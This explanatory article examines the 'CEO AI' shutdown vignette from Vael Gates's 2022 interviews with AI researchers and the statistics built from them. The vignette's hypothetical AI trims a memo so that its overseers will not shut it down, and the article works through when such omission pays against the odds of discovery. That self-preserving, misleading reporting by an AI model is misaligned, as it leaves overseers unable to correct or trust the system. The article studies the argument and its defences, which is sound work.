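# The AI-CEO shutdown vignette in Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers

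## The interviews and the story of the AI chief executive

The shutdown vignette is a short story about an AI chief executive that leaves information out of a memo so that its overseers will be less likely to shut it down. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 and told the story to most of them. Gates then asked whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and whether this is dangerous. The story illustrates an instrumental incentive, which is a reason to seek something, such as staying switched on, because it helps achieve another goal. Many arguments that AI could escape human control depend on such incentives, and the researchers disagreed about whether they would arise.

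### Who took part

Gates's background was in cognitive science, with a 2021 doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, on computational models of how people collaborate. By June of that year Gates was planning an "ethnography of AI researchers", though its scope was still open, according to Stanford HAI's short biography *Vael Gates* (2021). Gates then conducted the interviews during a fellowship at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI and its centre for international security. When one interviewee asked what the project was for, Gates described belonging to the AI alignment community, the people who work on getting AI systems to do what humans want, but not doing technical work in it.

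The 97 interviews came in two batches. Eighty-six belonged to an academic study under an ethics review board, and Gates (2022) said in a talk at Stanford that June that they took place between 2 February and 4 March. The other eleven formed a separate series, whose interviewees agreed beforehand to the release of anonymized transcripts. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes six of the eleven as authors at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and the other five as people whose opinions about safety seemed particularly useful, mostly senior researchers at specific organizations. The project's web page, *Interviews*, lists 92 people, the 86 plus these six, as a random selection from the two conferences' 2021 submissions, and the other five as outside recommendations. In the June talk, Gates spoke of accepted papers, which would be a narrower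 pool than submissions. Of the 97 interviewees, 83 let the project publish their transcripts without their names.

Gates recruited interviewees by cold email. The email introduced Gates as a Stanford postdoctoral fellow studying how active AI researchers see AI and the future of their field, and it gave sample questions, including one about the largest benefits and risks of AI. Gates left out any mention of AI safety, or of the dangers of advanced systems in particular, to avoid biasing the sample. Interviewees were paid for their time, and the eleven were paid more than the rest.

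The conversations took place over Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates followed a script loosely and often argued back when an answer seemed weak. The timing matters for interpreting the answers, because Gates presented GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as the state of the art, and the main study closed shortly before a run of papers on new AI models came out in April and May. Russia invaded Ukraine partway through the study, and some interviewees brought up the war.

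### The questions that came first

Gates always asked other questions before bringing up the memo. *Interview with cvgig*, a transcript from 24 March 2022, gives the usual order in full ("cvgig" is a code name for a computational neuroscientist). Gates first asked about the interviewee's field, then what excited and worried them most about AI, and then what the world might look like in fifty years or more.

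Gates then gave a short speech about progress in AI. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had set off the deep learning boom, and ten years later GPT-3 could write some text, translate, code a little and do some mathematics. If money, talent and better hardware kept coming, the same line of work might lead to very general systems, or it might reach a limit and need a new paradigm. Gates asked whether, either way, there would ever be something like "a CEO AI or a scientist AI", and if so, when. The CEO AI was at first a benchmark, meaning a machine with the mental abilities to take over any present-day job, and became a character in a story later.

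Gates then described the CEO AI's instructions, which were to maximize profits while trying not to run out of money, exploit people or cause side effects. Gates explained that nobody is good at turning human values and preferences into mathematics that a system can optimize. A mathematical statement of what a system is trained or told to achieve is called its objective function, though several interviewees said "loss function" instead. For the alignment question, Gates asked what the interviewee thought of the claim that very intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", with dangerous results. The neuroscientist agreed completely, and doubted that a society or even a single corporation could settle on an objective function.

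The instrumental question, the one attached to the memo, came next. Gates told the Stanford audience that it was there to meet the reply that people will test a flawed system, find the fault and correct it, as they do with other technology. That is an engineer's natural reply to the claim that designers will get the objective somewhat wrong. But if a flawed system has a reason to avoid correction, trial and error may stop working, and there may be only one chance to get the objective right.

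Gates asked whether the interviewee had heard of AI safety, and then of AI alignment, only after presenting both arguments, so researchers judged the claims before they heard the name of the movement that makes them. The neuroscientist had just endorsed the central claim of alignment research but had never come across the term "alignment". Gates usually ended by asking what might lead the person to work on such risks and whether the conversation had changed their mind. Gates did not always get that far, and in some interviews the early questions took so long that Gates never asked the instrumental question.

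### The memo

In the 24 March telling, the CEO AI plans many steps ahead and can model the people around it, including how they model it. It is pursuing profit within its constraints, and it notices that some of its plans are failing because people shut it down. Under a "basic safety constraint", humans must also approve any big plan, and they have asked for a one-page memo. The AI has to condense a great deal of information into a page that a person can follow. As it does, it realizes that if it includes certain facts, the reader will shut it off and the profit will become less likely, so it leaves those facts out.

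Gates then explained that the system's incentive to preserve itself arose because it was "an agent optimizing towards any goal", not because anyone had built it in. Gates asked whether such systems would "have an incentive to behave in ways to ensure" that they kept running and were not "shut off or limited in pursuing their goals", and whether this was dangerous.

Suppose the CEO AI expects a profit of *V* if it keeps running and nothing if it is shut down. Let *p* be the chance of shutdown if its memo includes an awkward fact, and *q* the smaller chance if the memo omits it. The expected profit is (1 − *p*)*V* if the AI includes the fact and (1 − *q*)*V* if it omits it, so omitting it adds (*p* − *q*)*V*. This calculation includes no term for the value of existing or the fear of ending. The same inequality holds if the goal is preventing malaria cases instead of making a profit, provided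 that the system can do more for its goal by running than by stopping.

The calculation also relies on the story's assumptions that the objective gives no weight to honesty toward the overseers and that omission carries no penalty. None of the constraints that Gates listed mentions honesty. If the overseers would discover the omission with probability *d*, and the objective included a penalty *C* for being discovered, the system would gain from omission only when (*p* − *q*)*V* is greater than *dC*. A designer can adjust *C*, and oversight, meaning checks on the system's plans by people or by other AI systems, can raise *d*. The interviewees' two most common objections concern these two terms.

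The CEO AI's act is mild. It leaves out of its memo the facts that would lead the humans to shut it down, which it can do without writing a false sentence. The humans keep all their formal power to do so, and the AI does not disable its off switch, copy itself to another computer or threaten anyone. Later in the same interview, Gates described something much harsher, an agent with incentives to gather resources and power and to work against the people around it, and asked about existential risk. Someone could find the memo scenario plausible and still reject the later one.

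### Different tellings

Gates's script was only approximate, and the story varied between conversations. In a shorter version, the CEO AI first decides to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is disrupting its plans, and then thinks of the incomplete memo as a way to do so. In the 24 March version, it is already writing the memo when it realizes what effect certain facts would have. The shorter version sounds more like plotting, though the logic is the same.

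A more important difference is the role of human approval. In the longer telling, approval is a safety rule placed around the CEO AI, whereas in the shorter one it is part of the loss function. The system in the shorter telling is therefore scored on whether people say yes, and the thin memo helps it score well by keeping them badly informed. A machine learning researcher might well think of stronger outside checks as the remedy for the first problem and a better training signal for the second.

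Gates also changed the conclusion drawn from the story. On 24 March, Gates attributed the incentive to optimizing toward any goal at all. In the shorter version, Gates attributed it to optimizing for goals that may not perfectly match what people want, which is a weaker claim and easier to accept. A system whose goal included keeping its overseers well informed would be a counterexample to the first claim but not to the second. Two interviewees who heard different versions could therefore both answer "yes" and have agreed to different claims.

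At least one interviewee, David Duvenaud, seems to have heard no version of the story. Duvenaud is a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto. *Interview with David Duvenaud*, a partly redacted transcript dated 2 February 2022, the first day of the main study, mentions no CEO AI or memo in its published text, and Gates did not ask the alignment question or the instrumental question. Gates announced four sections of questions and asked first about Duvenaud's motivations for his work, then about his hopes and worries about AI, and then about what colleagues, policymakers and the media ought to believe. The question of when general AI might arrive came up as a "sort of unrelated question". The four-part plan looks like an early script that Gates later rewrote; later interviews dropped the questions about motivation, for instance. But Duvenaud already knew the AI safety literature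 well, and Gates may have adapted the conversation to that.

Duvenaud did raise a related worry unprompted. He expected people to notice too late that opaque systems were making most of society's decisions, by which time switching them off would be economically devastating. In his account, people's dependence on the systems is enough to keep them running, whatever incentives the systems have.

### Where the idea came from

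The argument behind the memo was about fourteen years old when Gates used it. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would probably show certain "basic drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adopted the underlying idea and named it instrumental convergence. He argued that some intermediate aims would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

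His first example is self-preservation. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists later, so it has a reason to keep existing. This holds to some degree, under a fairly wide range of conditions, even if its designers didn't make it value survival for its own sake. Gates makes the same point in the remark about self-preservation.

Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like the ones people feel. He noted that most people file their tax returns for good instrumental reasons, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The CEO AI's omission is likewise best read as a means to its goal. Bostrom also doubted that an advanced program would always care about its own survival as a particular program, since software can copy itself. It would instead have reason to protect the pursuit of its goal. Gates's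 wording allows for this because it covers limits on a system's goals as well as shutdown.

In the June talk Gates quoted Bostrom's thesis and then a line about a robot sent to get coffee, from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Carlsmith (2021) had already treated the argument at greater length and more cautiously in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, arguing that agents much more intelligent than humans would plausibly have "instrumental incentives" to seek power over people if their objectives were problematic. That condition makes his version closer to Gates's shorter telling than to the longer one. Philosophers still dispute how strong the thesis is. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, contends that none of its leading defences makes it strong enough to support the argument that AI will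 seek power and disempower humanity.

Russell's robot illustrates the logic vividly, but Gates's company adds overseers whom the AI must get past. A chief executive has open-ended goals, authority over money and people, and superiors who know the business mainly through the executive's reports. Readers who have worked in a large organization will be familiar with memos that are accurate but misleading. The page limit also matters because every one-page summary leaves things out, and an overseer who sees only the page cannot easily tell strategic omission from ordinary editing. The vignette also bears little resemblance to the *Terminator* films, which many of the interviewees were tired of hearing about.

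The setting has a weakness, though, because the overseers in the story rely on a single page written by the system they are supposed to check. A researcher can fairly answer that no competent company would arrange things this way. Gates also could not point to a real case in 2022, and told the Stanford audience that no current system showed such incentives, probably because none reasoned well enough or worked in a complex enough setting.

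## Why researchers accepted or rejected the argument

The instrumental question combines two claims, that the incentive would exist and that it would be dangerous, and a person can accept one without the other. When Gates asked the Stanford audience this question in June 2022, nearly everyone who typed an answer agreed, but one person wrote "Yes, on the incentive, unsure of the danger." Before finishing the full analysis, Gates (2022) had the impression that the interviewed researchers were much less likely to agree than the audience was, and less likely than they had been to agree on the alignment question. Gates attributed this partly to what a "yes" would imply about how dangerous advanced systems might be.

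Many of the researchers' answers were quick reactions to an unfamiliar story. Gates wrote in reply to a reader of *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that most interviewees had not thought much about the world fifty years ahead, and that arguments from the larger sample were generally less carefully worked out than those of the five people picked for their views on safety. Several of the objections have stronger defences than interviewees could produce in an hour-long Zoom call.

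### The reason to avoid being stopped

The case for accepting the argument is Bostrom's point that a system has a reason to avoid being stopped if it can do more for its goal by continuing to run. Stuart Russell and the deep learning researcher Yann LeCun have argued about this. LeCun told the BBC that people would not build human drives such as self-preservation into robots. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* quotes Russell's reply that LeCun's view is "simply and mathematically false", because a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself. Russell is right that leaving out a survival instinct isn't enough to prevent self-preservation. But "any goal whatsoever" is too broad, since a machine whose goal is to switch itself off at five o'clock has no reason to be running at six. The argument works for goals that the system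 can serve better by continuing to run, which include most of what a company would want from a chief executive.

Suppose, for illustration, that the CEO AI values its plan at 100 if it runs and 0 if people stop it. If a full memo carries a 40% chance of shutdown and a trimmed memo 10%, their expected values are 60 and 90, so the AI has an incentive of 30 to leave information out.

Honesty is the better choice only when *dC* is greater than 30, where *d* is again the chance of discovery and *C* is the penalty for it. If the overseers catch one omission in ten, *C* has to exceed 300, three times the value of the whole plan. If they catch half, it has to exceed 60.

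According to *Interviews*, researchers most often rejected the argument because they thought that nobody would design the objective function so that such incentives arose or caused trouble, and that people or other AI systems would be watching. Both objections are sound in principle, since better design (a higher *C*) or better oversight (a higher *d*) could make honesty the better policy. The dispute is over whether anyone could make *dC* large enough in practice. *Interviews* also links to an interactive walkthrough of common responses and possible counterarguments.

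### Designing the incentive away

The computational neuroscientist whom Gates interviewed on 24 March gave an answer that is hard to classify as accepting or rejecting the argument. In *Interview with cvgig*, the neuroscientist first said that everything depends on the objective function, and called it "pretty ridiculous" that a robot chief executive would maximize profit instead of the happiness of the people in the company or the wider population. This resembles the design objection, but the neuroscientist added that "even in a circumstance like that" one could imagine a great many things going wrong, as in Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, where simple rules have perverse results. The neuroscientist noted that tiny changes to an image can already make a neural network give a wildly different answer, said that a larger system would have vastly more unintended consequences, and concluded,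 "I certainly wouldn't do this."

I would not read this as a rejection of the argument.

The neuroscientist objected to building the CEO AI with that goal, and expected trouble if somebody built it anyway. Later in the interview, Gates said that a system optimizing for all of human values "is in some sense the goal" of alignment research. A better objective is easy to describe, but the neuroscientist had already doubted that any society or company could agree on one.

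A designer with more modest aims could keep the profit goal and add a penalty for misleading memos, but this requires a way to measure omissions. A one-page summary of a large business leaves out nearly everything, so the designer must say which omissions count. "Include anything that would change the reader's decision" is a sensible rule, but applying it requires predicting that decision well, and in the story the CEO AI is the one that can do so. Penalizing only discovered omissions also gives the system a reason to choose ones that are hard to find. If *C* is 300 and an omission has a 5% chance of being discovered, the expected penalty is only 15, and the system still gains by trimming the memo.

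A better answer for the objectors than the penalty is to build a system that is unsure what its goal should be. In the questions after the Stanford talk, Gates said that such an AI has an incentive to ask people what they want. Suppose 60 of 100 plans are good and worth 100 each, and the other 40 would do something people hate and are worth −100 each. With full memos, people stop exactly the 40 bad plans, and the average value across all 100 plans is 60. With trimmed memos, they stop only 10 of the bad plans, and the average falls to 30. The shutdown rates are the same as before, but the full memo is now worth twice as much as the trimmed one because shutdown protects what the system cares about.

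The advantage of honesty depends on people stopping the right plans. If only half of the plans they stopped were bad, both kinds of memo would average 20. David Duvenaud, the Toronto researcher who seems not to have heard the memo story, raised a closely related problem when Gates interviewed him. A system trying to serve a person's real preferences never observes them directly, and the person may be mistaken, lying or unable to explain something important. When the person eventually asks it to stop, it can take their word, but Duvenaud thought it would then never do much beyond the obvious to improve their life. Or it can overrule them for their own good, as a parent would. He saw no way around this. A system sure enough of its own judgment would have a benevolent reason to trim the memo.

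### Watching the system

Gates said that good human oversight would be very welcome, but that assigning a person to watch an AI's decisions would not be enough, since the AI might think better than the person and deceive them. The memo makes the overseer's job especially hard because omissions are harder to catch than false sentences, which a reader can check against the facts. To catch an omission, the reader has to suspect that something is missing and know where to look.

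A defender of oversight can reply that the overseers need not rely on the one-page memo alone. Auditors could check a random sample of memos against the underlying records. Another AI could read everything the CEO AI had read and list what the memo left out, with no one-page limit. These checks might work without any special penalty. If overseers catch a fraction *d* of omissions and simply cancel the plan when they do, the trimmed memo is worth 90(1 − *d*), and an honest memo is worth more once *d* exceeds one third. That seems achievable against a careless system, but it is much harder to tell whether it is achievable against one that can predict how the auditors will search. The second AI would also need to have no reason of its own to let omissions pass. The disagreement is about how capable the checkers are compared with the system they check.

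Other interviewees said that people could physically stop the AI. Gates often replied that a system as good at reasoning as a person might foresee the attempt and, for instance, copy itself onto the internet. That reply assumes a much more powerful system than the memo story requires. A simpler reply is that people in the story can stop the AI whenever they like, but this doesn't help because they don't know they have a reason to.

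Another suggestion was not to tell the AI that it can be shut down. Gates answered that a system operating in the real world would work out that machines can be switched off. The CEO AI has even less need to be told, because it has already seen shutdowns ruin its plans.

Duvenaud and the computer scientist Michael Littman were the two interviewees who let Gates publish their transcripts under their names. Littman has since expressed general confidence in human control. *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), a podcast page from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), quotes him as saying "Programs are not in charge, they're programs." He was talking about AI in general, not the memo. His remark is hard to fault as a statement about who should hold authority, but the overseers in Gates's story are also in charge and still approve a plan they would have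 stopped if they had known more.

### Doubts about the planner and the danger

Some researchers doubted that such a planner would exist. One anonymous interviewee, code-named "7ujun", thought of GPT-3 as a collection of many personalities learned from internet text. The interviewee asked how much the presence of the others would interfere with one personality's "ability to create and execute plans", whether it wanted to kill everyone or do something mundane. This is a good objection to treating every language model as a single agent with a goal. The calculation about the memo depends on there being one system whose goal stays the same over time.

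Readers discussed the point in comments on the transcripts Gates posted to LessWrong, a discussion site. One replied that the "CEO-bot" would presumably be trying to be coherent, whereas GPT-3 was trying to produce any of the text it had seen. The same reader noted that incoherence also makes a system less capable, so developers have their own reasons to remove it. Another reader, whose reply I find less convincing, thought consistency mattered less than it seemed, because almost anyone who suddenly became chief executive would deal with the problem a subordinate had just brought in, and different personalities in the same job would often make the same choices.

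 A company that pays for a CEO AI is paying for something that can carry a plan through.

Several interviewees objected that an AI would never become conscious. Gates tried to steer people away from that subject, and the objection misses the argument, because an AI can compare 60 with 90 without being conscious. Gates had more sympathy for those who said that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until they are closer. People who worried about AI in the 1950s could hardly have made much progress without knowing about deep learning, and if general AI were 300 years away, waiting would make sense. Gates thought it might be 10, 20 or 40 years away, and so wanted people to start work. Someone who raised this objection could still agree with Gates that the AI would have an incentive to avoid shutdown, and disagree only about when general AI will arrive.

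Some researchers worried more about people misusing AI than about badly designed systems, and others, thinking of the recent invasion of Ukraine, put nuclear war first. The neuroscientist, asked earlier what might cause society to collapse, named climate change, pandemics and nuclear war ahead of AI. These are reasons to work on other problems, but they don't answer the question about the memo.

### How far the general argument goes

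The most developed criticism of the general argument comes from philosophy. Thorstad distinguishes claims that people often conflate when discussing instrumental convergence. The weakest, which he calls Goal Realization, is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The case for existential risk depends on this last claim, which Thorstad finds unproven.

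He says, for example, that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals does not pursue one of them regardless of the others. Russell gives this little attention in his remarks about the coffee robot. He argues that because the robot has a reason to keep existing, it would kill anyone who threatens it on the way to the coffee, which follows only if the robot cares about nothing except coffee.

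Thorstad's point can be added to the worked example as a term *h*, which measures how bad the omission is by the CEO AI's own standards, whether or not anyone finds out. The CEO AI then does better by being honest when *h* + *dC* is greater than 30. A system that cared enough about honesty would write the full memo even if nobody were watching, and the design objection is strongest as a claim that AI systems will be built to care that much.

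Thorstad accepts that training can give an AI the wrong goals. He cites an agent that learned to collect keys though its designers wanted it to open chests, and another that put a bucket over its head so it would see fewer unwatered tomatoes. But these were simple systems, and he thinks language models understand human instructions and morality far better. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

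This is weak evidence about the memo. An answer to a hypothetical question shows that a model can state the right principle, but not that it would act on it during a long task. Infecting all of humanity is also an unusually easy case. People condemn bank robbery but often leave awkward facts out of memos, and a system that learned its values from human writing might pick up both attitudes. Its *h* could be very large for mass murder and close to zero for leaving an awkward fact out of a summary.

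Thorstad also examines a formal defence, a theorem that the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They model an agent that moves between states, each carrying a reward, and ask what happens when the rewards are shuffled among the states. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while an agent that keeps running can reach many others. For example, a very patient agent might be able to settle in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown. If the ten rewards are all different, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a tenth of the shuffles. The theorem generalizes this idea, and Turner and colleagues conclude that agents optimizing for an average objective would tend to avoid shutdown.

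Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can count sheep but from which it can never return. By the same method of counting, most shuffles of the agent's values now favour Dreamland. If this correctly predicts what agents will do, engineers can make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour. Thorstad adds that agents do not get their values by shuffling. He values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her, and the fact that one could swap the values assigned to these acts on paper does not mean he is close to being a robber.

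These points seriously weaken the theorem as a forecast of how trained systems will behave. They affect the memo much less, because Gates specified profit as the CEO AI's goal, so there is no need to count how many other goals would also favour staying on. Thorstad's criticism applies instead to Gates's generalization on 24 March that the incentive arises in an agent optimizing toward "any goal", and most strongly to the later question about existential risk.

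He also thinks that the point about avoiding shutdown is a reply to people who say we could simply switch off a system bent on disempowering humanity, and that it gives no reason to think a system would have that goal in the first place. Gates used the instrumental question similarly, to answer people who expected to test and correct a flawed system. That answer matters even if the flaw is not catastrophic. If the CEO AI's goal is only slightly wrong, each memo it trims gives its overseers one fewer chance to notice, and they keep approving plans based on the information it selects.

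## What the published analysis counted and how far to trust it

In early 2023 Maheen Shermohammed, working with Gates, published a statistical analysis of all 97 interviews. Of the 91 researchers who gave some response to the instrumental question, Shermohammed counted 55 (60%) as finding the argument "valid" and 36 as finding it "invalid". A different and equally reasonable counting rule gives an acceptance rate of 44%.

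### Turning conversations into counts

The researchers answered in conversation, so someone had to classify what they said. According to *AI Risk Discussions website*, the post that announced the results, Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang labeled passages in the transcripts with short tags such as "valid" or "invalid". A researcher who wavered could get both tags, and Shermohammed's rule was to count anyone who ever said "valid" as valid.

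The result depends on how people who called the argument both valid and invalid are counted. Fifty-one people said at some point that it was invalid, but only 36 were put in the "invalid" group. The other 15 must be among the 55 counted as valid, which leaves 40 of the 91 (44%) who said only "valid". If a few of the 36 were merely uncertain, more than 15 people said both and fewer than 40 accepted the argument throughout. If every objection had counted as a rejection, 51 people would have rejected the argument and 40 accepted it. *Interviews* describes the participants as "pretty split", which is a fairer summary than either count.

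Shermohammed's rule makes sense for someone who starts with an objection and then drops it, because that person has accepted the argument. But the rule treats someone who conceded the point in passing and then thought of a decisive objection the same way, and the totals don't show which came last. Gates did look at the order for another question, whether general AI would ever arrive. Thirty people said at some point that it would not, and nine of them also estimated when it would. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports that Gates checked four of the nine and that the denial came first each time. If the 15 people who wavered on the instrumental question behaved similarly, many of them moved toward Gates's position while Gates was arguing for it.

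The alignment question produced almost the same result. Of the 95 people who responded, 55 were counted under "valid" and 40 under "invalid or other", so acceptance was 58%. Fifty-eight people called the argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 called it both valid and invalid. These counts don't support Gates's early impression that researchers agreed much less with the instrumental argument. Perhaps they agreed with it more grudgingly, which the tags would not record.

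However, the same people did not reliably accept both arguments. Of the 82 researchers who later answered a follow-up email, 47 had accepted the alignment argument, 46 the instrumental argument and 30 both. If the two answers were unrelated, about 26 to 29 people would have accepted both. Gates uses acceptance of both as the main measure of sympathy to arguments about AI risk, reasoning that it is more robust than either answer alone. That is doubtful, because the two answers were barely linked. Either researchers regard these as separate claims, or the tags are too noisy to show the connection.

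### Differences between groups

Shermohammed also compared fields of research, using labels from the researchers' websites and Google Scholar profiles. The group sizes below are for the instrumental question, and one person can appear in several fields.

| Field | People | Rejected the instrumental argument | Rejected the alignment argument |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robotics | 8 | 50% | 38% |
| Computer vision | 19 | 47% | 57% |
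| Optimization | 13 | 46% | 38% |
| Natural language processing | 11 | 45% | 58% |
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 44% | 56% |
| Computational neuroscience or biology | 9 | 44% | 50% |
| Applications or data analysis | 19 | 42% | 42% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 42% | 30% |
| Computing | 6 | 33% | 67% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 32% | 35% |
| Near-term safety and related | 17 | 29% | 18% |
| Inference | 9 | 22% | 12% |

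The apparently large gap between robotics and inference comes from small groups, four people out of eight against two out of nine. Even the 15-point gap between computer vision and deep learning, two of the bigger groups, is about the size of its standard error. The results also depend on how researchers are labelled. When Shermohammed grouped people by how they described their work in the interview, the share of applied researchers who rejected the instrumental argument fell from 42% to 26%. Gates warns that the field analyses "were chaotic and should not be trusted". Unsurprisingly, researchers in safety-related fields were relatively receptive to both arguments under either set of labels.

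People who had heard of AI alignment were more likely to accept the instrumental argument, but the correlation was too weak to appear in Shermohammed's list of correlations with *p* below 0.1. For the alignment argument, acceptance can be estimated at roughly 64% among the 39 or so people who had heard of alignment and 53% among those who had not (30 of about 57). Prior exposure might make people more receptive, or receptive people might be more likely to come across the subject.

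The better-supported difference is between the 73 of 97 researchers who said at some point that general AI would arrive and the rest. The 73 were more likely to accept the instrumental argument, with a rank correlation of 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1 (89 people, *p* = 0.012). For the alignment argument, the correlation was 0.28. Both correlations are modest, but they are similar and have an obvious explanation. The question is about "highly intelligent systems", and someone who expects none to exist has little reason to grant that they would be dangerous. Beliefs about *when* such systems would arrive showed no consistent pattern across the two questions.

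Researchers who accepted both arguments also tended to be at higher-ranked universities, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people (*p* = 0.002). For the instrumental argument alone, the correlation was 0.24 (*p* = 0.047). This is weak evidence that stronger researchers find the arguments more convincing, because the result came from a very wide search. One of the two tables of correlations pairs 12 answers with 31 background characteristics, giving 372 pairs. If there were no real relationships, about 18 or 19 pairs would still be expected to have *p* below 0.05, and 17 did. The other table, which used the website labels for fields, had somewhat more, with 26 out of 360. Shermohammed did not correct for the number of comparisons and warned against calling the results significant.

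### Changed beliefs and new work

On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed the 86 participants in the main study, and 82 (95%) replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take new actions in their work.

Among the 46 people who had accepted the instrumental argument, 54% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 11% had taken new actions. Subtracting them from the totals leaves 36 people who had rejected the argument or given no answer, of whom 17 (47%) reported a lasting effect and seven (19%) had taken new actions. The pattern was reversed for the alignment argument. Of those who had accepted it, 45% reported a lasting effect and 19% had taken new actions, compared with 60% and 9% of the rest. Gates concluded that accepting the arguments did not predict whether an interview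 would have an effect, which seems right.

A more basic limitation is that the follow-up question, "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?", didn't specify which beliefs or in which direction they moved. A researcher who came away more sceptical could truthfully answer yes. The question also covered the whole conversation, so nobody can credit the 51% to the memo story.

A better predictor was whether people said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something. Of the 58 who answered that question, 24 (41%) said yes, and they were considerably more likely to later report a lasting effect (a correlation of 0.49). The 41% is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated.

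Gates's choice of whom to ask affected the question about working on alignment even more. Gates counts three people who already did such work, 13 who were interested with reservations and 35 who said no, with no usable answer from the other 46. Gates usually avoided the question with people who had rejected the arguments, so as not to annoy them. Only eight of the 36 who rejected the instrumental argument have an answer on record, compared with 41 of the 55 who accepted it. Among people with an answer, 25% of those who rejected the argument and 27% of those who accepted it were interested. The shares are 6% and 20% if people without an answer are included, so the larger gap reflects who was asked. Eight people are still too few to establish that accepting the argument made no difference.

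None of the 13 researchers who said they were interested in alignment research later reported taking a new action at work. The 12 who did report one had either said no to alignment research or had no answer recorded. Some of these 12 may have changed a project or a decision without thinking of it as alignment research.

### Who took part and who was asking

Gates chose at random whom to email from the two conferences, but the 92 interviewees were not a random sample, because few of the people emailed took part. In a comment on the released transcripts, Gates recalled a response rate usually below 5%, which implies more than 1,800 emails. Gates thought this had biased the sample toward friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn the money. The email did not mention AI safety, so there is no particular reason to think that worried researchers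 were more likely to reply. Still, the views of the whole group could be quite different from those of the interviewees, and the sample's margin of error (about ten percentage points either way) does not account for this.

The sample was also young, with a median age of about 30, estimated from graduation dates. Of the 97 interviewees, 38 were doctoral students and 57 worked in the United States. The interviewees were publishing or trying to publish at leading conferences, so their reactions are worth having, but most were not senior figures with long experience in the field.

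The interviewer may have affected the results as much as the sample did. Gates argued the case for concern, and in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* compared the conversations to therapy, where the relationship also affects people's openness to change. Gates thought that coming across as friendly, knowing the arguments and having a Stanford post had all helped. This makes the percentages harder to interpret, because a sociable person paid by a pleasant interviewer may say "yes, that seems valid" partly to be agreeable, and under Shermohammed's rule one such remark is enough to count.

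A sceptical interviewer who defended the opposite view might have obtained a noticeably lower figure.

The tagging adds further uncertainty. Huang did most of it, while Gates helped and occasionally corrected tags but did not check them all. The taggers could see a person's other answers when labelling a passage. Shermohammed and Gates called the process "somewhat haphazard". The choice of tag could be hard. For example, one tagger might record the neuroscientist's answer in *Interview with cvgig* as a design objection and therefore "invalid", and another as agreement about the danger. Other people can retag the published transcripts and see how often they reach the same answer.

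Skipped questions are a smaller problem here than they were for willingness to work on alignment, because only six people didn't answer the instrumental question. Acceptance under Shermohammed's rule would be 57% if all six had rejected the argument and 63% if all six had accepted it.

The question combined two claims, one about the incentive and one about the danger, and more careful tagging would not separate them. The tag for the most common objection, which was about design, doesn't separate them either. So the 36 rejections cannot be read as 36 denials of instrumental incentives. Asking about each claim separately would have settled this with little extra effort.

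### What the conversations were good for

A questionnaire could have reached many more people and asked everyone the same questions, but it would have been worse at showing how firmly people held their answers. When Gates asked the neuroscientist when general AI might arrive, they said it was too far off to estimate well, and then said "50 plus years". Gates asked whether that meant a hundred years or a thousand, and the neuroscientist didn't know. A survey would have recorded a number, or nothing. Few survey forms would also have had room for a caveat the neuroscientist added later, while explaining why they doubted that larger models would be enough. They said this was not work they wanted to do, "which is maybe biasing my response".

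The format also let people raise points Gates had not asked about. Seventeen said that misuse of AI was a bigger problem than badly aligned systems, 11 that other large-scale risks were more serious, and seven that they would need to know what type of general AI was coming before working on its safety. These are minimum figures, because anyone who held the same view but didn't mention it was not counted. The interviews are better evidence of which objections researchers make than of how many researchers share each one.

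The interviews were not exhaustive, however. One reader of the transcripts on LessWrong wished Gates had asked an interviewee to describe some experiments they had suggested, which might have shown whether Gates and the interviewee really disagreed.

Much of the project's purpose was outreach, and its website was meant to be forwarded to technical researchers. Shermohammed and Gates advised people doing this outreach to discuss whether general AI is coming at all, to have examples of recent progress ready, and to distinguish the risks of advanced AI from misuse and from the problems of present systems. They also noted that many researchers assume companies or governments are already handling the danger. Gates stressed offering concrete technical problems close to a researcher's existing work instead of general philosophical ideas. This fits what the interviewees said, since almost all of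 those interested in alignment wanted to learn more or needed a specific research question or some incentive. But Gates did not test whether offering such problems leads more researchers to work on them.

Gates also planned to approach more researchers in inference and reinforcement learning and to give less attention to computer vision and optimization. The field comparisons can support little, so they are weak grounds for leaving anyone out.

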